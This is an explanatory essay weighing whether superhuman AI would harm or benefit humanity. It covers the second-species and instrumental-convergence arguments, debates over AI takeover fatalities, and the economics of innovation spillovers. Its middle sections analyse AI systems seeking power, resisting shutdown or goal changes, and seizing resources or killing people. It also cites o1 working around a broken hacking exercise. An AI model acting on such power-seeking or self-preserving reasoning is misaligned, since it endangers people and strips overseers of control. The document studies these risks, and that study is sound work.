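# Whether AI systems more capable than people would threaten or benefit humanity

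## What does the question mean?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers disagree sharply about what would happen to humanity if one succeeded. Some expect people to lose control of the world or die out. Others expect living standards to rise faster than they ever have. Part of the disagreement is about facts nobody knows yet, such as what goals these systems would have. But much of it comes from two older intuitions, both supported by ordinary experience, about what happens to a weaker party that lives beside a stronger one.

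One intuition about AI comes from the fate of other species. People plan and cooperate better than other animals. As they spread, they took over the land that other animals lived on and drove many species extinct, mostly without ill will. Writers on AI call the same reasoning about machines the "second species argument". *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a catalogue from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the argument in four steps: humans dominate other species mainly because they think and coordinate better; a new "species" with abilities superior to those of humans would therefore dominate humans in the same way; AI will in effect be such a species; so AI will dominate humans.

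The other intuition comes from living among other people. Hardly anyone could design a water pump, a vaccine or a suspension bridge, but nearly everyone is better off because someone around them can. Someone who moved from a country full of good engineers to one with none would expect to end up poorer, and would not feel safer for being the cleverest person there. On this view, capable neighbours are an asset, and more capable neighbours are a bigger one.

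Both observations are true. Whether an advanced AI system would be more like the farmer who clears the forest or the engineer next door depends on several separate things that the phrase "more capable than people" combines.

### Capability, power and goals

Capability is how well an agent achieves goals across many tasks, whatever those goals are. Power is control over resources and over what others can do. Capability helps an agent gain power, but a dull person who inherits a throne may have far more power than a brilliant mathematician. AI Impacts lists a similar objection to the second species argument, which is that elephants are far cleverer than beetles, but it isn't clear that they rule over beetles. It also lists the objection that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store what they learn and pass it on. More capability can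 even be a disadvantage. Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, points out that a negotiator who is unable to make concessions sometimes gets better terms than one who can.

These objections apply more strongly to intelligence in the narrow sense, the kind that puzzles measure, than to capability in the broad sense. An agent that beat people at persuasion, strategy and making money would be better at the activities by which people acquire power. It might still start with no power, and it might face opponents who have a great deal.

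A system's goals are separate from its capabilities. The blog The Deep Dish contrasts a pocket calculator, which solves problems that few people could do in their heads but wants nothing, with an amoeba, which acts on its own behalf but is barely more intelligent than a rock. Knowing how capable a system is therefore tells you little about what it will do. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users do not want. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes misalignment as a difference between an AI's goals and those of its creators. A misaligned system is not necessarily hostile, since an unwanted goal may be harmless. A well-aligned system can still endanger some people, because it may faithfully serve an owner who wants to rob them.

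A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The definition doesn't specify the system's goals or how much it controls.

No superintelligence exists as of December 2026, but AI has gone past the best human efforts in some fields. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He found it by working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Progress on long software tasks has been about as fast. The nonprofit METR measures the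 length of a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly twelve hours (with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours), up from five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

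The same systems do worse where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with OpenAI's records of real work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the tasks AI can complete are 33 times as long in the estimates as in the records. This matters for power as well as capability, because running a company or a government is mostly work that can't be checked automatically.

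### Zero-sum and positive-sum

People who argue from the fate of other species tend to picture a contest over a fixed stock of resources. Economists call this zero-sum, because one party's gain is always another's equal loss. In a positive-sum situation, the total can grow. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a stronger and a weaker party begin with 100 units of wealth between them. Three things might happen next.

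| Outcome | Stronger party | Weaker party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| The stronger party seizes 20 units | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The two parties trade | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| The stronger party seizes 20 units and puts them to better use | 130 | 20 | 150 |

The possibility of trade makes the situation positive-sum, whereas it would be zero-sum if the only possibility were seizure without any improvement. Trade creates 30 extra units, which economists call the surplus. Here the stronger party gets 20 of them and the weaker party gets 10.

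The outcome in the bottom row is positive-sum but not good for everyone. The total is the largest in the table, 50% larger than at the start, but the weaker party has lost half of what it had, leaving it exactly as badly off as under plain seizure. Someone who looked only at the total would miss this loss.

Some writers use the term in a stronger sense. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* uses "positive-sum" to mean "Pareto-improving", which means that at least one party gains and nobody loses. In the table, trade meets this definition and the bottom row does not, though both increase the total. An argument that shows only that AI will make the world richer does not show that nobody will lose, though readers often come away believing that.

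Even in the row for trade, where the weaker party's wealth rises from 40 to 50, its share of the total falls from 40 percent to about 38. The 50 units matter for buying food, but the share may matter more for outbidding a rival, financing an election campaign or fighting a war. Someone can therefore lose influence while growing richer every year.

A stronger party may prefer the bottom row to trade when the weaker party is valuable for what it has, such as land or energy, rather than for what it can do. Grace (2023), writing about the common remark that people do not trade with ants, argues that stealing can generally replace trade only in an "imaginary zero-sum world". Ants could clean the inside of pipes or chase pests off crops if anyone could make a deal with them, and nobody can get those services by robbing an anthill. The argument is a good one for services, but it is much less reassuring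 for land or energy, because the stronger party may be able to take those and put them to better use than their owner did. The bottom row describes such a case, and it is positive-sum.

### Three harms and two baselines

The word "threaten" covers outcomes of very different severity, from people becoming poorer than they are now to human extinction. Between these is loss of control, in which people can no longer use votes, property, protest or force to decide what happens to them.

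People could lose power without becoming poor. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a forecast in which the future resembles "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In that future AI pays for everyone, as oil does in the comparison, and hardly anyone's work matters. But the essay also observes that cheap AI labour removes one of the main reasons governments have for looking after their citizens, who would then depend on goodwill and habit. Losing power also need not mean extinction. Among the replies to the second species argument, AI Impacts notes that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out.

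The harms may nevertheless have a single cause. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) observes that people ordinarily turn competence into influence by earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. An AI that did everything better than people, and had different goals, would beat them at all of these. Grace doubts that people could be unemployable and still compete at political strategy. Mass unemployment would then be the most visible part of a general loss of power, and ruin could follow "in one crushing step" or through a great many small, familiar ones. Grace allows that unemployment need not lead to extinction if AI systems cared about people in the right way, and that an AI that set out to kill everyone might do so while most people still had jobs.

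One doubtful step in this argument is from losing work to losing everything else. Pensioners and landlords do not compete for jobs, yet they keep both income and influence because courts and governments uphold their claims. Grace answers that AI systems would also outclass people as investors and political actors, so people's claims would last only as long as whoever held the real power chose to honour them. This is plausible in the long run, but it is little help in estimating how long that would take.

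Whether a more capable agent benefits people depends on the comparison. It is common to compare life with the agent to either life today or the life people would have had without it. Suppose dealing with the stronger party raises the weaker party in the table from 40 units to 50. The weaker party has gained compared with today, but if it would have reached 60 by its own efforts, the stronger party's arrival has left it 10 units worse off. Conversely, if disease or war would have reduced it to 25 and help keeps it at 35, it has less than it does today but more than it would have had without the help.

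The two intuitions use different baselines. The extinct species example compares the world before and after, while the engineers example compares a world with engineers to one without them. The second comparison is the right one for deciding whether to build an AI system, but it is harder to make because a world without superintelligence could still have AI. Weaker systems that people direct might supply many of the same medicines and inventions, so only the gains beyond those count in favour of the more capable agent.

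The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. A large gain for a few thousand owners of AI companies could raise the human total while most people lost, as in the bottom row of the table, except that both columns would represent human beings.

### Cheap thinking and new agents

*AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026) clarifies much of the disagreement between the two intuitions by describing advanced AI as two distinct developments that happen to arrive together.

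One is a large increase in cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking of every sort. Until recently, nearly all of it came from people, whose numbers grow slowly and who are expensive to hire. Grace compares the change to the move from gathering wild plants to farming. The Riemann proof is an early example, in which an AI did a great deal of thinking towards a person's goal. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

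The other development is the arrival of new agents, which Grace calls "guys", that pursue their own aims. Until now, people could add agents that mattered to human affairs only by having children, so the number of agents grew slowly and each new one had a human mind. Companies can start huge numbers of AI agents, and nobody has a good understanding of what these agents value or what they would do if people could no longer stop them.

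The flood of labour suggests the positive-sum argument. More and cheaper thinking should lead to more inventions, which can benefit people besides their inventors, and Grace says that a vast supply of it, taken alone, "seems actively great". The new agents suggest the zero-sum argument, since an agent with its own aims may want the same land, energy and computers that people need. These pairings are loose, because new agents can also be customers and partners, and cheap thinking can do harm even when it has no aims. Today each person has one brain's worth of thought and uses part of it to look after their own interests. If a few owners could buy vast amounts of thinking, ordinary people would find it much harder to see through propaganda or negotiate for themselves. Grace rates that as bad, though not fatal.

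Grace thinks that each of these changes alone would probably not threaten extinction. The danger is that they would happen at once, with most of the new thinking controlled by new agents whose values do not favour people. So people could in principle take the cheap labour without the agents. Grace doubts that they will, because an AI that acts by itself is worth much more money than a set of tools that need a person to use them.

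## Why might a far more capable agent take what weaker parties have?

If companies do build agents with aims of their own, those agents would not have to hate anyone to be dangerous. The argument that they would take what people have needs only four premises:

1. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an agent that no longer exists cannot reach any goal.
2. People hold resources. They could also switch the agent off or build a rival to it.
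3. A strong enough agent can take the resources and end the threat at little cost.
4. The agent does not care about people enough to leave them alone, and nobody stops it.

A simple comparison makes the argument more exact. Let V be what the agent gains by taking people's resources and removing them as a threat. Let C be what the taking costs it, T what it would have gained by dealing with people peacefully, and K the value it places on people keeping what they have. The agent takes if

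V > C + T + K.

An indifferent agent has a K of zero, and an overwhelmingly strong one has a C close to zero. C depends on how well people can fight, and T on what they can offer. Most of the dispute about the four premises is over whether V is positive for nearly every agent and whether even a tiny K would be enough to save people.

### Different goals, same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the first premise in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea more generally in 2012. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom called such a goal convergent if attaining it would raise the chance of success for a wide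 range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the usual examples. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee if it is destroyed. An AI that wants more paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because it would then make fewer. Money, energy, information and better thinking help with almost any goal. Most of these are kinds of power or ways of getting it.

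Bostrom's inference conflates three claims that Thorstad (2026) distinguishes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that people permanently lose control of the world. The third claim is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

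In the bank example, Thorstad is held back by his concern for other people, the law and the risk of prison. Without these, it is hard to see why he would leave the money where it is. So the example does little to weaken the first premise, and the argument depends more on the fourth. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be as mild as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, so someone has to show that AI systems will be misaligned badly enough to accept the ruin of humanity in pursuit of their goals.

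The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that obeys an order to cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and it refused on the obvious moral grounds. This makes the idea of an AI that follows orders too literally look dated, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI's motives. An AI could know exactly what people would object to and still not be motivated to avoid it, and it gives up nothing by refusing a hypothetical plan.

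Nobody knows what a future AI will want, so some philosophers have tried assuming complete ignorance of its desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent with random desires and asks which choices it would tend to make. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

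Two small calculations show how such biases arise and how much they can differ in size. Suppose the agent must pick one of three doors. Two doors each lead to a fixed prize, and the third leads to a coin toss between two other prizes. The agent values each of the four prizes at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, and averages are seldom extreme, so the third door is best 7 times in 24, or about 29 percent of the time, instead of a third, which is a mild bias against leaving the outcome to chance. Now suppose that one door leads to a single prize and another to a free choice from 99 others. The agent's favourite is behind the second door 99 times in 100.

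Seizing the world's power stations would give an agent many more choices later, but the attempt would leave a great deal to chance. When a reader raised a decision in which the bias toward having more choices conflicts with the bias toward leaving less to chance, Gallow replied that he had "no idea" which would win out. He also expected objections to how he spreads probability over the agent's desires. This is the real difficulty, because companies train AIs, and the resulting desires may be far kinder or far more ambitious than random ones.

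Tarsney's verdict is somewhat more favourable to Bostrom. He models an agent's future as a branching tree of choices and chance events, and counts a goal as convergent if an agent with random final goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. Power qualifies, though to a degree that depends on how it is defined. But knowing that an agent has reason to seek power often isn't enough to predict which of two options it will choose. Command of an army and a billion dollars are both forms of power, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants to do. Prediction is easier for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since control of nearly everything would include whatever it wanted. So the first premise is of little help in predicting what a middling AI system with middling opportunities would do, but of more help with the superintelligence that people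 are worried about.

Other critics object to the model of the agent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories about instrumental goals assume a mind with one overriding aim, whereas evolved creatures have no single measure of success and no separate part of the mind that stores values. That is true, but people are evolved creatures with many aims, and they still cleared forests. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality in choosing means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI might let its makers correct it, which would be very good news, but it would still have a use for energy until they did. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, holds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Such an account matters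 when extra resources would raise an agent's chance of success only from 99.9 percent to 99.91, because it determines whether so small an increase gives the agent a reason to acquire them.

### Goals that need little

An indifferent agent that only wants a tidy garden has no obvious use for the Sun. Some people stop working once they have a million dollars, and an AI might similarly stop acquiring resources once it has enough.

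Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments prevent anyone from building it, responded to this hope in a September 2024 essay. He argued partly on commercial grounds. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he wrote, the company would call that a failure and build another. He thought easygoing systems might well exist, but that nobody would put them in charge of much.

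The other part concerns training, in which companies reward models for solving hard problems. The successful attempts tend to be those in which the model notices its errors and tries another approach. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hacking exercise in which the program that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. o1 found a way to start a new copy and get the answer from it. He compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without having any feelings about pawns. A version that occasionally let its opponent take one would be harder to build.

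But a persistent agent needn't want ever more resources. Stockfish never tries to acquire a second chessboard, and an agent could work tirelessly at a limited task and then stop. The argument requires the agent to have at least one aim that more resources would always serve. Yudkowsky thinks it probably would. Training might leave an AI with a hundred wants, and only one of them has to be open-ended. He adds that laziness is unstable, because the easiest course for a lazy agent might be to build a servant that isn't lazy. Omohundro had made a similar point about self-improvement in *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). An AI repelled by the thought of changing its own code might build proxy agents to do what it could not.

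The strength of the jumble argument depends on how the wants interact. If an agent has ninety-nine modest wants and one open-ended one, several of the modest wants may conflict with what the open-ended one would lead it to do, just as Thorstad's sense of fairness conflicts with robbing a bank. Yudkowsky's argument requires that no other want counteract the open-ended one, but many of the other ninety-nine could.

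Competition could also lead a far more capable agent to take what weaker parties have, because even an agent that wants little else may want resources to defend itself. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that within 10,000 years somebody will turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into machines, mostly because the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Rivals would do this because whoever has more machines has an advantage, and even a single coordinated power would do it because it could always convert the machines into something else later.

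### People as a threat

People could be a problem for an AI even if they owned nothing worth taking. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) observes that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves could not. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them all closely enough to prevent this, or than protecting everything it owns from whatever they built next.

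Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI from human feedback, replied beneath Soares's essay that an established AI would need very few resources to contain people. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman pointed out that running several superintelligent guards for every living person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

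Those replies hold for an AI that has already won. One that is only a little more capable than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI projects, and Christiano accepts that such an AI might find killing most people the easiest way to prevail. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill around a quarter of people on average, if nothing else has driven humanity extinct. In the comments, he notes that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI gaining control gradually would only provoke a stronger response by killing people early. Readers objected that an AI, unlike the leaders of a coup, wouldn't want a population to rule.

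The objection is fair, but people threaten an AI most when it is only moderately stronger than they are, which is also when attacking them is riskiest. An AI could also stop people from building a rival without killing them, by controlling the chip factories and data centres. Soares's point is therefore a strong reason to expect an AI to take people's power, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill them.

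### The price of Earth's sunlight

Optimists often say that the solar system is huge, so a superintelligence could have nearly all of it and leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replies with a sum. Earth catches a disc of sunlight whose radius R is Earth's own, about 6.4 million metres. By then the light has spread over a sphere whose radius d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

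πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), it would have to give up at least this share of the energy to keep Earth lit. Leaving a gap in the collectors would waste more, because some of the light would miss Earth, unless other collectors further out caught it. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault does not give that amount to everyone who would like it.

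The comparison shows that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it away. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit, but he would do so because he wanted the biscuit, not just because he had $170 billion. Likewise, the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would give up little by sparing Earth, but that does not give it a motive to do so. People could not count on buying the sunlight either, because Ricardo's law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that they could make more out of it than a superintelligence could.

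Yudkowsky argues that a large solar system would not protect people from an AI that didn't want to keep them alive. An AI that did want to would need little energy to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 800 gigawatts, about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to rebut the argument from size. It does not show that the AI would care nothing for people, and he does not say that it does. Several readers noticed that Arnault is an awkward example for any broader argument, because he has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times $77. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. The essayist Gwern replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that people have no guarantee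 that an AI would choose them.

The Arnault analogy is also awkward because the stranger who writes to him is asking for a gift, while people already have their sunlight. One reader proposed asking instead whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77. Nearly everyone who would refuse to give a stranger $77 would also refuse to kill a stranger for it. A perfectly indifferent agent would see no difference between the two cases, but the optimists and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a far more capable agent would be perfectly indifferent.

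### Early costs and late costs

The $77 represents what an AI would give up to spare people once it had surrounded the Sun. People would first have to live through the years when the AI's factories were spreading over Earth, and in those years the AI would mostly lose time by sparing them.

The biosphere would matter far less as fuel in the second period than in the first. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all the living matter on Earth would yield at most as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. That might be a useful boost to an AI confined to Earth, but an AI that had the Sun's whole output would get the same energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

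Christiano thinks the by-products of fast industrial growth, which could wreck the climate, are much more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere is. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion by more like a month than a year, and that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. The fraction is so small because the resources lie among the stars and would take a very long time to collect, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

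Greenblatt's estimates are similar. He expects that sparing Earth would delay the AI systems by probably less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. Saving people without saving Earth would take even fewer resources. An AI could boil the oceans while keeping people in shelters, or scan everyone's brain and run the minds on computers, which might take about a trillionth.

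These figures assume that the AI can wait without losing much, which may not be true. Suppose two equal AI powers each double their number of factories every month. If one pauses for a month to spare people and the other doesn't, the first will have half as many factories as the second from then on, which is a third of the total instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have owned, whereas a lone AI would lose a hundred-billionth by pausing. Christiano considers this sort of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI might also refuse to wait, although he expects impatient systems to care less about taking over.

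### Would slight concern be enough?

If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, then a K of a billionth would be enough for the AI to spare them, which Christiano argues is a very low bar. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist, and on many other odd causes. He argues that minds produced by a messy process have messy preferences, and he knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that would make one confident an AI will not care at all, particularly about the civilisation that created it.

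Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on what it wants, is almost as hard as making it care properly. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness came from particular social conditions, in which people were good at detecting those who only pretended to care, so it helped to really care. An AI may not have developed under that pressure. Commenting on another Soares essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano grants that arguments like this are a reason not to generalise too confidently from humans, but he does not see how they could make the chance of slight kindness in an AI nearly zero.

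A reader of Greenblatt's essay objected that caring slightly about something does not mean devoting a small share of one's resources to it. I think this is one of the best objections in the exchange.

Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than one percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about people might not leave them even a billionth of the reachable universe, because that may be an entire galaxy and the AI might prefer to use it for something else.

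Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern. Some preferences give way whenever there is a better use for the resources. Others work more like a constraint, and he thinks that even fairly calculating people would not wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy. An AI could have either kind. The reader thought the second kind was natural in humans but a poor fit for agents trained by reward. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that would settle this.

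Greenblatt's numerical guesses all assume that misaligned AI has taken over. He thought it about 85 percent likely that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether because they cared about people or because some other power, perhaps an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He gave a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of a race, impatience or error. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adding deaths from the takeover and from AI systems that actively want to harm people, he arrived at a 25 percent chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average.

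Greenblatt called these low-effort notes, and he later became less hopeful, putting the chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons at about 35 percent. One reader who accepted the outline of his argument put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent, while Greenblatt had started from 85 percent. The two agree on what sparing people would require but differ widely on motive, so their final figures depend more on their views of AI motives than on anything about takeovers.

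### Survival and a good life

Even if an AI cared strongly enough, it might care about the wrong thing. Soares says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. People who preserve the environment might edit the suffering out of it if they had enough power. He expects an AI that cared slightly about something like humans to alter us too, and to end up preserving a facsimile of us.

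Christiano finds this an odd picture of kindness. Ordinary people who want to help someone try something else when they discover that the person hates the proposed help. They can see that murder is bad for someone without a complete theory of what is good for that person. This seems right about people who are trying to be kind to a particular creature, but an AI's concern might not take that form. One reader who detests factory farming and wishes chickens well admitted that a future without any chickens wouldn't bother him at all.

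*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists ways an AI might honour a wish for "free people getting what they want" and still make people miserable. It might grant every wish, including the first one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect something stranger if an AI cared at all. Another reader worried that an AI with a trillionth part of kindness might also have a trillionth part of spite. Christiano accepted that an AI might have strong wishes about people that conflict with their own, but disputed the claim that it would kill them out of indifference.

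## How do weaker parties gain from others' inventions and infrastructure?

People can gain a great deal from an inventor who cares nothing for them, mostly because any number of people can use the same idea. A chemist who develops a drug purely for the money still leaves the world with the drug. So the argument that weaker parties benefit from more capable neighbours does not require those neighbours to be at all kind.

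### Ideas cost the same however many people use them

Economists call a good nonrival if one party can use it without leaving less for others, as with a recipe but not a sandwich. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) builds a theory of economic growth on the difference between rival and nonrival goods. It treats technology as instructions for combining raw materials. For example, people once used iron oxide to add colour to things, and new instructions later let them make video cassettes by coating plastic tape with the same material.

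His main example is a computer disk drive. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 of them a year in one factory with 100 workers. To make 200,000 a year it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need to design the drive again. Now suppose it had spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive. Two factories would then turn out three times the original amount of storage, although the firm had only doubled everything it put in. If F(A, X) is the output from ideas A and rival inputs X, such as factories and workers, then

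F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

A firm that sold each drive for what it cost to make would never recover the cost of the design. Either a government pays for the design or the firm charges more than the cost of production, which it can do only if patents, secrecy or encryption stop others from copying the design. Romer calls technology "partially excludable" because its owners can usually keep out some users but not all.

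Romer contrasts a design with a skill, such as the ability to add. Training a second person to add takes as much work as training the first, a person who can add can't be in two places at once, and the skill is lost when that person dies. All human skill has these limits, but an AI system's skill is software. Once a company has trained a system to prove theorems, it can copy that skill about as easily as a firm can copy a blueprint. Each running copy still needs chips and electricity, which are rival goods, so whatever one copy is using is unavailable to other users. Advanced AI would therefore make skill far easier to spread, but it would also add a very large new source of demand for chips and power.

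### Who ends up with the value?

Nonrivalry lets an invention benefit everyone, but who gains depends on the price. Suppose an inventor spends $10 million designing a water filter that costs $5 to make. Ten million households would pay up to $50 for one. Another ten million, much poorer, could pay at most $6. The table shows what each group gains at three prices, in millions of dollars.

| Price of a filter | Inventor | Better-off households | Poorer households | Total |
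|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 420 | 0 | 440 |
| $49 | 430 | 10 | 0 | 440 |
| $5 | −10 | 450 | 10 | 450 |

If rivals could make a clumsy imitation for $8, the inventor could charge no more than that. The inventor would keep less than 5 percent of the value and still be glad to have designed the filter. With no imitators, the inventor could charge $49 and keep 98 percent. If anyone could copy the design exactly from the first day, the price would fall to $5. Every household would buy a filter at that price, but none would exist, because nobody would spend $10 million on a design without being able to recover the money. The poorer households do best if the inventor has exclusive rights just long enough to recover the cost and everyone can copy the design afterwards. The $10 million estimate of their gain is too low because it is based on what they can pay, and clean water may do them as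 much good as it does anyone else.

Real inventors seem to be closer to the $8 case than the $49 one. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated from US business data for 1948 to 2001 that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. They captured around 7 percent at first, and competition reduced that share by about a fifth each year. Nearly all the rest went to buyers, through lower prices and better products.

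Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, ask what research is worth to a whole country. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research budget, which is about 2.7 percent of national income. But every later advance arrives a year late, so the country is about 1.8 percent poorer in each future year than it would have been. If people discount the future at 5 percent a year, a permanent gain of 1.8 percent is worth 36 percent of one year's income. The benefit from each dollar of research is therefore

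(0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3 dollars.

The method usefully counts failed projects as well as successful ones, and it excludes any gain a firm makes merely by taking another's customers. Its weakness is that it assumes growth would stop without research. Jones and Summers try several less generous assumptions. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the figure falls to $4.90. Including the cost of the new equipment that puts ideas to use lowers it to between $4.00 and $5.30. Counting longer lives and better products, which national income measures badly, raises it again. They settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate, before counting any benefit to other countries.

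Other economists have studied individual firms, which can reveal losers as well as winners. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated two effects of a firm's research: other firms working on similar technology learn from it (a spillover), and competitors lose customers to the firm. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in state and federal tax breaks that alter how much firms spend on research. They found that the gains from learning outweighed competitors' losses, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

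Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 on 1,985 US firms. They measured how close two firms were in technology by the kinds of patents each held, and how directly they competed by the industries each sold in. An extra dollar of research brought an annual return of 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the firm that spent it.

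By this measure the firm gets almost a quarter of the return, roughly ten times Nordhaus's figure. The two estimates measure different things. Lucking and colleagues estimated the return on a little extra research and counted the extra output of firms, while Nordhaus tried to count all the value that reached buyers over half a century. The exact share is uncertain, but in both estimates most of the value goes to someone other than the inventor.

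The competitors' losses deserve more attention when the inventor is an AI. A company that makes better pumps takes customers only from other pump makers, but an AI that did nearly every kind of work better than people would compete with almost everyone who works for a living. Averages from the past can't show how large those losses would be.

### Brilliant newcomers

The flight of Jewish scientists from Nazi Germany is perhaps the closest thing to an experiment in gaining more capable neighbours. The regime began forcing them out of the universities in 1933. Of the 535 professors and lecturers in chemistry at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States.

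Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared two groups of Patent Office technology classes. The émigré chemists held patents in 60 classes. Other German chemists, but none of the émigrés, held patents in another 106. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

Moser and colleagues checked whether the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to flourish anyway. They used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when none of them could have been choosing a field to suit America, and found an increase of 71 percent. The estimates shrink most when the calculation lets each field continue its own earlier trend, so neither figure is exact, but the effect is clearly large for 26 people.

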